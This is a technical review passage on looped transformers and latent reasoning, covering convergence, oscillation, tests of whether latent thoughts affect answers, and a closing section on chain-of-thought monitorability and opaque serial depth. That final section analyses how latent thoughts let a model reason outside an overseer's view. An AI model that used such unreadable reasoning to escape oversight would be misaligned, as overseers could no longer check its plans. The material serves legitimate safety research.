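A settled model can also appear to be changing, because each loop contains several layers. Suppose a loop has two layers, where the first halves a number and the second adds 2. Starting from 4, the state becomes 2, then 4, then 2 again. The state is at a fixed point of 4 when checked once per loop, but checking after every layer shows it cycling between 2 and 4.

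Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the whole block has a fixed point, each layer inside it has one too, and these points can differ between layers. They then measured four models on 256 GSM8k problems. Huginn, Parcae (a looped model with 770 million parameters) and a Llama model converted to loop six of its layers all settled quickly into such cycles. Each layer's attention pattern then stayed nearly the same from loop to loop. These cycles differ from Geiping and colleagues' orbits, in which the state at a given layer keeps changing from loop to loop.

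### Small steps don't mean the state has stopped

The fourth model, Ouro-1.4B, never reached a fixed point. Its steps shrank, but the state kept drifting over all 128 loops. Small steps can add up. If loop $k$ moved the state by $1/k$ in a constant direction, the hundredth step would be only 0.01 long, yet the state would travel another 2.3 units between loops 100 and 1,000. Ouro was trained with four loops, so most of this drift occurred outside its normal use.

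The direction of the steps matters as well as their size. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, 2025) trained a model of GPT-2's size that loops layer 4, then layers 5 and 6 together, then layer 7. Within each looped part, the steps shrank sharply over the first five to ten loops. Late in training, the cosine between one step and the next levelled off at about 0.5 to 0.65, a turn of 49 to 60 degrees. If every turn were in the same plane, the state would go round once in six or seven loops. But the state has 768 dimensions, so it could also keep turning into new directions, and the averages over tokens don't distinguish these two possibilities.

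Pappone and colleagues used this pattern to decide when to stop looping. Geiping and colleagues had considered stopping once the step $\Delta_k$ is short enough. The new rule stops once the change between steps is small twice in a row:

$$\lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1} \rVert < \tau$$

Loosening the threshold $\tau$ from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in prediction quality. With the older rule, quality fell once the threshold passed 0.001. However, two steps of equal length $s$ at an angle of 49 to 60 degrees differ by $0.83s$ to $1.0s$, so the two rules measure nearly the same quantity on such a path. Part of the newer rule's advantage may come from waiting for two small values instead of one.

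### What makes a loop stable

Blayney and colleagues compared untrained 12-layer models to find out which parts of the design matter. None of the models settled without re-injection of the input, and most settled with it, although Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers remained unstable.

They also trained a set of matched controls, based on a Parcae model with 140 million parameters. Parcae's update has the form

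$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + N(h_t, e)$$

where $A$ determines how much of the old state carries over directly, $e$ is the embedded input and $N$ contains everything nonlinear. Blayney and colleagues replaced $A$ with a single number and trained versions with values from 0.25 to 1, using at most 16 loops. At 0.25, the model could run well beyond 16 loops without its predictions getting worse. At 1, the state kept growing and the predictions deteriorated. Since the versions differed only in this number, the experiment shows that carry-over affects stability, which comparisons of finished models such as Huginn and Ouro can't establish.

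Stability doesn't guarantee correct answers. Yang and colleagues trained small looped models on four-digit addition. Models that normalised the running state kept it within bounds, but when they ran for longer than in training, they settled on states that gave wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues therefore trained for both accuracy and stability. Their method, STARS, varies the number of loops at random and penalises the spectral radius of the loop's Jacobian (the size of its largest eigenvalue). Calculating the eigenvalues of such a large matrix would take too much computation, so STARS multiplies a vector by the Jacobian and estimates the radius from how much the vector stretches. At eight loops, Ouro-1.4B's GSM8k performance was 20.47% below its peak. With STARS, the drop was 8.26% and the peak was 4.01% higher.

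### Convergence and correct answers

If a model's fixed points are correct solutions, extra loops should help by bringing the state closer to one. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) built puzzle solvers on this principle. They used noise and random starting states in training so that the solver would reach good fixed points from many different states. They measured convergence by how far one more update would move the state.

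The solver trained with at most 16 iterations. It solved 99.8% of very hard Sudokus when given up to 1,024 iterations and several random starts per puzzle. Accuracy rose with convergence, but more iterations increase both, so the correlation doesn't show that convergence produces the right answer. The state sometimes converged to a wrong grid, as Ren and Liu saw in HRM, and then only a new start could help.

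Networks with equal accuracy can also reach their answers by different kinds of motion. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained tiny looped transformers, with states of 16 numbers, to report whether an input was positive or negative. In some trials the input disappeared halfway through, so the network had to remember its decision. Ten networks that differed only in their random initial weights all reached an accuracy of 1.000.

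Kim then tracked the fixed point for the wrong decision while increasing the evidence against it. In five networks, this point merged with a saddle point and both vanished, so the state could move to the right decision. In one network, the fixed point remained but became unstable, and the state circled around it. In another, the wrong decision stayed stable over the whole range of evidence. Three networks had only one stable decision.

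These differences affect how long the computation takes. In networks of the first kind, the number of loops grows as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the distance of the evidence from the point where the wrong decision vanishes. Evidence a hundred times closer to that point therefore needs ten times as many loops. Kim predicted the times from derivatives of the trained network, to within a few percent of the measured values. A network of the circling kind did not follow this law. Its state took about 42 loops to go round once, and it escaped only when the evidence was 29% stronger than the level where circling began. Kim held the architecture and the task constant, so the initial weights must have caused the differences among the ten networks. It is unknown whether large language models vary in this way.

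### Does the oscillation do any work?

An oscillation might carry out part of the reasoning, or it might be a by-product that fades slowly after the reasoning has finished. Both can look the same in a recording. Suppose a small displacement from a fixed point follows

$$\delta_{t+1} = 0.95 \begin{pmatrix} \cos 45^\circ & -\sin 45^\circ \\ \sin 45^\circ & \cos 45^\circ \end{pmatrix} \delta_t$$

The eigenvalues are a complex pair of magnitude 0.95 and angle 45 degrees. The state circles the fixed point every 8 loops, and its distance from that point halves about every 13.5 loops, since $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.95 \approx 13.5$. After 32 loops it has circled four times and is still at 19% of its original distance. A plot would show a spiral even if the answer had not changed since the third loop.

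A slow oscillation can also delay the rest of the state. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, split the displacement into an oscillating part $u$ and a remainder $e$:

$$u_{t+1} = S u_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = A e_t + B u_t$$

Suppose $u$ is the spiral above, $e$ on its own halves at every loop, and both start at size 1. On its own, $e$ falls below 0.01 after seven loops. If $e$ also receives a tenth of $u$ at each loop, it takes about 52 loops to fall that far, because it then shrinks only as fast as the spiral.

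Park and Rusch tested this idea on HRM and on FPRM, a puzzle solver with seven million parameters that halts when its state stops changing. They first calculated the fixed point for a puzzle's correct solution and the Jacobian at that point. When the model's state came close to the fixed point, they halved or removed the oscillating part once, left the rest unchanged and let the model continue. The Jacobian accurately predicted how the rest of the state would respond and how much sooner it would settle. The intervention didn't change the decoded answer.

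FPRM's state oscillated from one side of the fixed point to the other at almost every step, while HRM's turned by a median of only 3.9 degrees. Removing the oscillation's contribution reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer passes in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM, but most of the settling time remained. Park and Rusch selected fixed points where an oscillation was the slowest part of the motion, so these figures don't show how often oscillations cause delays.

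Another experiment on FPRM shows that the timing matters. Park and Rusch halved the oscillating part of the update at every step after a chosen point. For comparison, they removed the same amount of motion from a direction that didn't oscillate.

| Change | Effect on accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Less oscillation, before the answer was final | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Less of other motion, before the answer was final | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
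| Less oscillation, after the answer was final | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

In FPRM, the late oscillation appears to be a by-product, while the early oscillation probably contributes to the computation. The evidence for the early contribution is weaker because the first two intervals overlap and the lower end of the effect is close to zero.

Park and Rusch built QRR, a solver that treats each token's state as a list of complex numbers and gives the same output if all of them rotate by the same angle. QRR can therefore stop when this rotation is the only change left. On hard Sudokus, it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. Its answer was correct 99.9% of the time when it stopped, compared with 91.1% for FPRM. On mazes, QRR took slightly more steps than FPRM, with a median of 42 compared with 36. QRR's states still oscillate in other ways, and its design allows those oscillations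 to contribute to the reasoning.

Nobody in these studies has removed an orbit from Huginn in the same way. Blayney and colleagues saw that the largest orbit they found hardly affected how attention spread over the text, which fits the by-product explanation. But that orbit was still present in the last 64 of 128 loops. An oscillation that shrinks by 5% per loop would shrink to about 4% of its size after 64 loops, so this one must fade much more slowly, if at all. Park and Rusch's results near a stable solution may not apply to it.

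### A sudden commitment

In global workspace theory, "ignition" is a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity that makes information available across the brain. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) looked for something similar in a 30-million-parameter looped transformer. The model learned 2,000 invented facts about 200 entities, without any ordinary language, and answered questions that required chaining up to ten of them.

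The correct answer first became the output layer's top choice after a median of one loop for one-fact questions and four loops for ten-fact questions. It usually remained the top choice in later loops. In the loop where it first ranked highest, the gap between the two highest scores typically grew by 5.8 to 8.0. Softmax turns differences in scores into ratios of probabilities, so this multiplied the ratio between the top two probabilities by roughly 330 to 3,000.

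By definition, the correct answer overtakes its rivals at the loop where it first ranks top, so Lam-Muir counts only the size of the jump as evidence. The fairest comparison was with 71 steps at which the correct answer was about as close to the top but didn't reach it. Of the 274 jumps, 96% were larger than the changes at 90% of those steps.

The result matches the suddenness and persistence of ignition, but Lam-Muir found no sign of a broadcast inside the model. The intermediate entities in the chain never became readable through the output layer, so Lam-Muir places the event at the readout, where a silent computation turns into a definite choice. The state could still contain intermediate steps, because Lam-Muir searched for them only through the output layer. Lu and colleagues faced the same limitation with Huginn.

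The hidden state also turned sharply at the moment of commitment, by about 53 degrees in the coordinates that the output layer reads. Seven or eight loops later, it was turning by only about 1 degree per loop. The commitment therefore appears in the hidden state as well as in the output scores. An ordinary step may have such a large effect partly because the state was shortest at the commitment. A sideways step of length 1 turns a state of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but it turns a state of length 1 by 45 degrees. The output layer normalises the state before computing the scores, so they depend on the state's direction and not on its length.

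These findings are all observational and come from one small model, which Lam-Muir trained from scratch to reproduce a published one. Lam-Muir proposes forcing the model to answer just before or just after the jump, but hasn't run that experiment.

### Motion that the output layer can't see

Lam-Muir earlier reported that the hidden state slowed down at the commitment, but withdrew the claim after finding that the pattern came from changes in the state's length. After the commitment, 96% of the squared movement changed only the length. An output layer that normalises its input ignores length, so the states (3, 4) and (30, 40) give the same output.

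Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, show how training can leave this length uncontrolled. If normalisation makes the loss $L$ the same for $h$ and any longer copy of it, the loss has no slope in the direction of $h$:

$$\nabla L(h) \cdot h = 0$$

Training on the prediction at a given loop therefore doesn't directly limit the length of that loop's state. But many looped models add each update to the existing state, so the state's length carries over to the next loop. Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 and 129 million parameters to predict text after each of four loops, without normalising the state between loops. The table gives the length of the final state and the perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

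| Output layer | 44M: length | 44M: perplexity | 129M: length | 129M: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | 39,207 | 6.04 | 56,051 | 5.35 |
| Normalised, with a penalty on length | 17 | 5.44 | 22 | 4.91 |
| Not normalised | 44 | 5.38 | 77 | 4.92 |

Changing the training objective or the output layer therefore controlled the length. Sharma and Vu also reset the length of every state in the finished models to its value after the first loop. In the models with a normalised output layer, this raised the loss by only 0.0004 to 0.0005, so the accumulated length contributed almost nothing to the predictions.

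The length does affect how much later loops can change the answer. An update of a given size turns a state of length 40,000 a thousand times less than a state of length 40. The models with the longest states predicted almost as well after one loop as after four, because the later loops hardly changed the states' direction. The state would seem settled to a researcher who measured only angles, even though measuring distances would show it moving further away at every loop.

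## Do the patterns found in latent thoughts drive the answers?

Researchers have reported two patterns in latent thoughts. In logic puzzles, Coconut's thoughts seem to hold several possible paths at once, and in arithmetic, CODI's seem to alternate between calculating and storing. Later experiments found both patterns in models that lack the feature supposedly responsible for them. Removing the thoughts hardly affects the answers to logic puzzles, but it makes arithmetic answers much less accurate. Even when a model can't answer well without its thoughts, its answers don't always depend on the information those thoughts contain about the particular problem.

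### Several paths in one thought

In a ProsQA puzzle, the solver reads statements like "every grimpus is a rorpus" and decides which of two invented categories someone belongs to. A breadth-first search would list every category one step from the person, then every category two steps away, until it reached one of the two options. Written reasoning follows one path at a time and can run into a dead end.

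Hao and colleagues looked for breadth-first search in Coconut by stopping it after one or two latent thoughts and making it write the rest of the solution. They calculated how likely the model was to name each category next. In one puzzle, a person called Alex belongs directly to four categories. After one thought, "lempus" was the most likely of the four, with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts, the most likely category was "rorpus", at 0.87, which follows from "grimpus" rather than "lempus". Across the test set, the probability was spread over several candidates after one thought and more concentrated after two.

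A breadth-first search would produce this spread of probabilities, but so could uncertainty about which single step to write. The model can also attend to the whole puzzle while it writes, so the probabilities don't come from the latent thoughts alone.

### A proof that the search is possible

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer can search in this way. The model receives a network of $n$ points joined by one-way links and must identify the one candidate, out of two, that can be reached from a given starting point. A two-layer transformer can do this with $D$ latent thoughts, where $D$ is the longest distance between two connected points. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers reasons in writing instead, the best known method takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, though nobody has shown that a shorter one is impossible.

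The construction gives each point $v$ its own direction $u_v$, with length 1 and at right angles to all the others. A thought that holds a set $V$ of points is their sum, rescaled to length 1:

$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V|}} \sum_{v \in V} u_v$$

In a graph where links lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E, the first thought holds A, B and C. To produce the second, the model attends to every link that starts at one of these points and adds the point where it ends. The second thought therefore holds all five points, whereas a written solution that began with B would have got stuck at D. The model can then check a candidate by taking the dot product of its direction with the thought, which is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, for E and 0 for a point outside the set.

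Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model of this kind on only the correct paths. It beat a 12-layer model that wrote out its reasoning, and its thoughts held several candidates at once, although training did not require this. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training produces such mixtures.

The proof shows what a transformer could do, which may differ from what Coconut learned to do. It also assumes that every token's direction is at right angles to all the others. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can't meet that condition in 768 dimensions, though the few names in one puzzle could come close.

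### Fine-tuning gives a different result from training from scratch

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compared Coconut models fine-tuned from ordinary language models with small ones trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models were based on GPT-2 and three other models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing all their latent thoughts lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one point. Applying the output layer to the thoughts showed that the final answer was the leading category throughout. In models that wrote out their reasoning, the correct next step led until the end, when the answer replaced it. The fine-tuned Coconut models therefore seem to work out the answer while reading the question and then copy it from thought to thought.

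This is consistent with what Hao and colleagues measured, because they made the model write a reasoning step. A model that had already computed the answer would still have to write one of Alex's immediate categories first.

The models trained from scratch did need their thoughts. Without them, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model and from 95.2% to 53.0% in an eight-layer one. The thoughts also held the correct next step alongside other possible next steps. These models had only 40 tokens to represent in 768 dimensions, which is close to the conditions of the proof. The width of the hidden state affected accuracy more than the number of layers did. But the drop to 13.8% probably overstates how much information the thoughts carried. Guessing between the two candidates would score 50%, so removing the thoughts must also have disrupted the model in some other way.

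### The same patterns without feedback

Aswal and colleagues tested both patterns with matched controls, using GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. One control keeps Coconut's training stages but fills the thought positions with learned pause tokens, which are the same for every problem. The model can still do some computing at these positions, because each passes through all the layers and can attend to the question. But the last layer's output is not fed back to the first layer, so the model has no latent thoughts in the strict sense. Another control keeps the feedback but changes the curriculum, drawing on other training stages 30% of the time. They also added thought positions to a GPT-2 that had not been trained on the task and to one that had learned to write out its reasoning.

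For the logic puzzles, they repeated Hao and colleagues' measurement over the whole test set. After each thought, they prompted the model with "Every" and recorded the probability of the categories at the matching distance from the start. With Coconut on GPT-2, the probability of categories on a correct path rose and the spread among candidates shrank, as expected. The pause-token model showed the same pattern. The model with the altered curriculum showed the reverse, even though it had feedback. Its probabilities were high at short distances and fell as the distance grew.

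So the pattern doesn't depend on feedback, and in GPT-2 changing the curriculum is enough to reverse it. This leaves open whether the models search at all. A pause-token model has 12 layers and the paths are at most six steps long, so it could conceivably search within a single pass. But most of the probability on the candidates went to those on a correct path, whereas a breadth-first search should also keep considering the wrong ones for a while.

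For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens to the thoughts and counted how often it gave an intermediate result from the written solution. It did so more often for the pause-token model than for CODI, although the pause-token model solved far fewer problems (26.4% compared with 41.8%). Coconut, the altered-curriculum model and even the model trained on written reasoning alternated between readable and unreadable positions, much as CODI did. On Llama, CODI itself did not alternate. The alternation therefore does not come from CODI's particular training method.

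They also checked whether the first thought matched the first written step, the second thought the second step, and so on. The match got much worse at later steps in every model, which they take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. That test is stricter than necessary. A model like Cywiński and colleagues' CODI model would fail it, even though the two intermediate results appeared in order, at the third and fifth thoughts.

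### What happens without the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the thoughts from the trained models.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2, altered curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
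| Llama, pause tokens | 99.8% | 99.8% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama, Coconut | 99.6% | 99.6% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama, altered curriculum | 99.8% | 99.8% | 51.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama, CODI | 99.8% | 99.8% | 44.6% | 23.5% |

On the logic puzzles, only the altered-curriculum GPT-2 lost more than a fraction of a point. Hao and colleagues had already found small differences on ProsQA, where Coconut scored 97.0%, a model with pause tokens scored 96.6%, and a model trained in stages with no thought positions scored 95.5%. Most of Coconut's advantage over written reasoning on these puzzles therefore comes from the staged training.

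Feedback helps in arithmetic. Coconut beat the pause-token model by 9.3 points on GPT-2 and 6.4 on Llama, and Hao and colleagues had found a gap of 10 points. The fall to 7.7% is harder to interpret because some of it must come from the unfamiliar input. Without its thoughts, Coconut scores below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 reached after training on questions and answers alone.

Oddly, the altered-curriculum GPT-2 got better at arithmetic without its latent thoughts. It may write out the solution instead, since its training kept returning to stages with written steps and few or no latent thoughts. Its accuracy without them, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% that GPT-2 reached with written reasoning. On Llama, removing the thoughts from the altered-curriculum model lowered its accuracy slightly, from 51.7% to 49.4%. That model was the most accurate of the latent-reasoning models on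 Llama, yet its thoughts showed fewer intermediate results under the logit lens than the base model's did.

### Swapping thoughts between problems

Aswal and colleagues tested whether the models use their thoughts when thoughts are present. They used causal tracing, which applies activation patching to one position and layer at a time, and copied in hidden states from a problem with a different answer. They also copied all the thought positions together, and all the question positions.

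On the logic puzzles, copying the question's hidden states restored the original behaviour in every model, while copying the thoughts had no effect, even in the altered-curriculum GPT-2, which had lost about four points without its thoughts. On arithmetic with GPT-2, copying a single thought had a small effect, but copying all of Coconut's or CODI's thoughts restored more of the original behaviour than copying the question did, so the thoughts can override a question with different numbers.

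On Llama, CODI's thoughts had the same effect, but Coconut's restored almost nothing, even though removing Coconut's thoughts had lowered its score by 21 points. If both results are right, Coconut on Llama needs something at the thought positions, but its answer to a particular problem depends little on what is there.

### Influence in a few directions

Aswal and colleagues also asked which parts of a thought could affect the answer. For each thought position, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the thought would raise the training loss fastest, on many problems. They kept the few directions that captured 95% of the gradients' total squared length. If the columns of $B$ are these directions, the edited thought is

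$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^\top h$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ deletes the part of the thought along these directions, $\alpha = 1$ leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it. For instance, if the thought is $(5,\ 0.1)$ and only the second number affects the loss, $\alpha = 0$ gives $(5,\ 0)$ and $\alpha = 50$ gives $(5,\ 5)$. As a control, Aswal and colleagues edited the same number of random directions.

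In arithmetic, deleting the sensitive directions lowered accuracy in every model, while deleting random ones had no effect. This is good evidence that only a small part of a thought matters. On the logic puzzles, deleting the sensitive directions did not lower accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed more answers than strongly amplifying random ones, in both Coconut and the pause-token model on GPT-2. Aswal and colleagues conclude that thoughts influence answers to varying degrees, and that even thoughts that appear unused have some influence.

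The amplification results support that conclusion less strongly. The experiments used values of $\alpha$ up to 100, which produce thoughts the model would never have on its own. The results show that a very different thought could change the answer, but this may be little evidence of what thoughts normally do. For the pause-token model on Llama, nothing happened until a sudden jump at $\alpha = 100$, which Aswal and colleagues suspect came from the unnatural input.

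They also looked at how the thoughts change from one step to the next. On GPT-2, most models' thoughts hardly changed during logic puzzles, so copying the previous thought predicted the next one better than a fitted rule did. In arithmetic, where the thoughts mattered more, Coconut's and CODI's thoughts changed in ways that a small neural network could partly predict. This suggested that thoughts that change more also have more influence on the answer, but the pattern didn't hold on Llama, where Coconut's thoughts barely changed during arithmetic even though removing them badly hurt performance.

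### One step at a time

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one thought at a time with zeros and counted how many answers changed. They tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B. In arithmetic, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more, while on CommonsenseQA, which has everyday multiple-choice questions, the share mostly stayed below 10%. Some thoughts, often those in the middle, affected more answers than others. The stronger base models changed fewer answers.

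Stopping the models early gave a similar contrast. On CommonsenseQA, the first few thoughts were enough for nearly all the questions that a model could solve. In arithmetic, the number of correct answers often kept rising up to the sixth thought. Both results are consistent with Aswal and colleagues' conclusion that models use the thoughts more in arithmetic.

Li and colleagues also traced how a change at one thought spreads to later ones. They changed thought $t$, made the model answer from a later thought $s$, and measured how far the output probabilities had moved:

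$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(s)}_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{t\ \text{changed}}\big)\Big]$$

Each step in written reasoning mostly affected the next, but in the latent models the strongest effect often skipped several thoughts. In Coconut, it often went from an early thought directly to the last. This is possible because the attention cache gives each thought direct access to all earlier ones.

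They then looked for competing answers in yes-or-no questions. Their score was the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so 60% for yes and 40% for no would give 0.4. When they scored the answers in the model's usual format, one answer dominated from the beginning. With a different prompt, the scores were much higher until the last thought. So whether the thoughts appear to hold two possibilities depends on how the researcher reads them. Li and colleagues had also kept only questions on which repeated runs gave both answers, which makes some sign of uncertainty likely. A model can give both yes and no substantial probability without following two lines of reasoning.

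### Is it the content or the position?

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim, based on models with three to eight billion parameters, that early thoughts are "causal hubs" that carry a reasoning plan. Some of their evidence supports this. One small edit to an early thought, in the direction that made the correct answer more likely, changed 24.1% of answers.

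But removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers, and keeping the first one reduced this to 8.7%. That two-point difference is weak evidence that the first thought has a special role. Transplanting all the thoughts from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, while transplanting a written chain of thought changed 95%. Chang and colleagues still interpret the transplants as a transfer of plans, because the effect was in the donor problem's direction 48.3% of the time. If the alternative was a shift away from the donor's answer, that figure is no better than chance. The edits show that a suitable change to a thought can steer the answer, but the transplants suggest that the thoughts' normal content seldom determines it.

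Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, separated content from position more carefully. Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to play chess, replacing the first two of five written sections of analysis with four latent thoughts, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded legal moves and, among those, good ones. Kshirsagar ran the same six tests on 100 chess positions before and after the reinforcement learning.

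| What filled the thought positions | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average thought, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The content of the thoughts made no measurable difference to how often the model played legal moves. Removing the positions slightly reduced the number of legal moves, and a repeat of the tests on the later model with 1,000 boards confirmed this small drop. The thoughts from different boards were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. That similarity alone is weak evidence, because small differences between vectors can carry important information. But replacing the thoughts with the average thought removed those differences,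 and the model played just as many legal moves.

The content of the latent thoughts might not matter here because the model still wrote out three sections of analysis before moving, so it could have worked out anything it needed in words. The model also never got better at chess, choosing the chess engine's preferred move only 9% to 10% of the time at every stage. The result may not extend to a model that does all its reasoning in latent thoughts.

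The last row of the table shows that zeros did far more harm than random vectors, presumably because the model had never received such an input. Li and colleagues used zeros throughout, so their counts of changed answers may partly reflect the effect of an unfamiliar input.

Two further results suggest that the chess model is neither unique nor typical. *CALR* (2026) examined a model with continuous latent thoughts. Replacing their content with that of another problem had almost no effect, while disrupting the positions lowered accuracy by 42 points. In Switch, a model tested on mathematics, the interventions ranked in the same order of damage as in the chess model, but random vectors did lower accuracy. According to Kshirsagar, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% with zeros, by 19 points when the latent step was skipped and by 9.5 points with random vectors. The test covered only problems that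 Switch had already solved with its latent thoughts, so no intervention could have raised the score.

The task explains some of these differences. Using the same base models across tasks, Aswal et al. and Li et al. both found that answers depended more on latent thoughts in arithmetic than on other tasks. However, Aswal et al. trained a separate model for each task, so training may have contributed. The base model also matters. With the same arithmetic task and method, Coconut's thoughts carried problem-specific information on GPT-2 but apparently not on Llama.

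### A stability score that doesn't measure stability

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied the path of the thoughts instead of their content. They ran CODI and Coconut, both based on GPT-2, on 8,792 arithmetic problems and concluded that CODI is a stable attractor while Coconut is unstable and expanding. The main evidence is a score that they call Lyapunov sensitivity:

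$$\lambda(t) = \log \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert}{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert}$$

The score is positive when a step is longer than the one before and negative when it is shorter. CODI's scores were negative throughout, and Coconut's had a sharp positive peak at the third step.

A Lyapunov exponent measures something else, namely whether two paths that start close together move apart. The score follows only one path, so it can miss this entirely. Take the rule

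$$(x, y) \to (x + 1,\ 2y)$$

and start at $(0, 0)$. The state moves to $(1, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$. Every step has length 1, so the score is always $\log 1 = 0$, which Duraipandian and colleagues would call neutral. But if $y$ starts at 0.001 instead of 0, the error doubles at each step and exceeds 1 after ten steps. The true exponent is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

The score can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose a model moves to 0, 1, 3 and 7 in turn, whatever its previous state was. The steps have lengths 1, 2 and 4, so the score is 0.69, which suggests expansion. But any error disappears at the next step. Something like this could happen in a model with latent thoughts, because each step may follow a different rule.

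Coconut's peak may also have an ordinary explanation. Duraipandian and colleagues report that its step from the second thought to the third was unusually short. If three steps have lengths 10, 4 and 10, the scores are −0.92 and then +0.92, and the positive score reflects only the return to normal step length. Six thoughts give four scores per problem, and their sum depends only on the first and last step lengths because the intermediate lengths cancel. These scores are too little evidence to support the claim that CODI's thoughts would converge if the model ran forever. The next thought also depends on the attention cache, so a thought is only part of the model's state.

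To compare neighbouring paths, Duraipandian and colleagues added random noise to the embedded question, reran the model and measured how far each thought moved, as a share of that thought's length. They report results for versions of CODI and Coconut trained with SIM-CoT's step-by-step supervision. At the two lower noise levels, thoughts moved further on problems the model got wrong, so sensitivity to noise could be a useful warning sign.

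Coconut's thoughts moved further than CODI's at every noise level. Duraipandian and colleagues attribute this to the shorter length of Coconut's thoughts, so it may not support the original conclusion. A shift of 2 is 10% of a thought of length 20 but 40% of one of length 5. The noise also reaches every thought directly, because each one attends to the question, so the test doesn't isolate how an error passes from one thought to the next. Adding a little noise to a single thought and tracking its effect on later ones would come closer to isolating this.

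## How much reasoning can a model do without writing it down?

If a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, an overseer has something to check. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that ordinary language models must write it out, because a result computed in the upper layers can get back to the lower layers only as a written token. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would probably take long chains of reasoning, so parts of the plan should appear in the text. Latent thoughts and loops weaken this argument because they let a model reason for longer between written tokens. How much they weaken it depends on how many consecutive steps the model can carry out without producing anything readable.

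### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. The paper treats a network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which transforms one number or combines two, for instance by adding or multiplying them. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that run in parallel count only once, so depth measures how much computation has to happen in sequence.

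Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part | Multiply by weights | Add four numbers in pairs | Set negative values to zero | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |

The total depth is 9. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of operations that an overseer can't read, so it is also 9 when no step is readable. Suppose an overseer can read the four numbers that leave the second hidden layer. Six operations come before that point and three come after it, so the opaque serial depth is 6. If the readable point came after the first hidden layer instead, the unread stretches would be 2 and 7, and the opaque serial depth would be 7.

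Different circuits can compute the same function $f$, and the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is any path through it. The size limit rules out a giant table that lists every answer. The written solution to the bottle problem has three steps in a row: 10÷5=2, 2×2=4 and 6×4=24. But a circuit can multiply 2 by 6 while it divides 10 by 5 and then multiply the results, so the depth is only 2. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a circuit they already have and report it as an upper bound.

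If the written tokens are the only readable points, the bound for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, is $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the text adds 20, because summing twice as many numbers in pairs takes one more round. The bound grows much faster for other designs. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the size of the hidden state and $K$ the number of latent thoughts.

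| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Network that carries a hidden state from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Latent thoughts, if nobody can read them | $K L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

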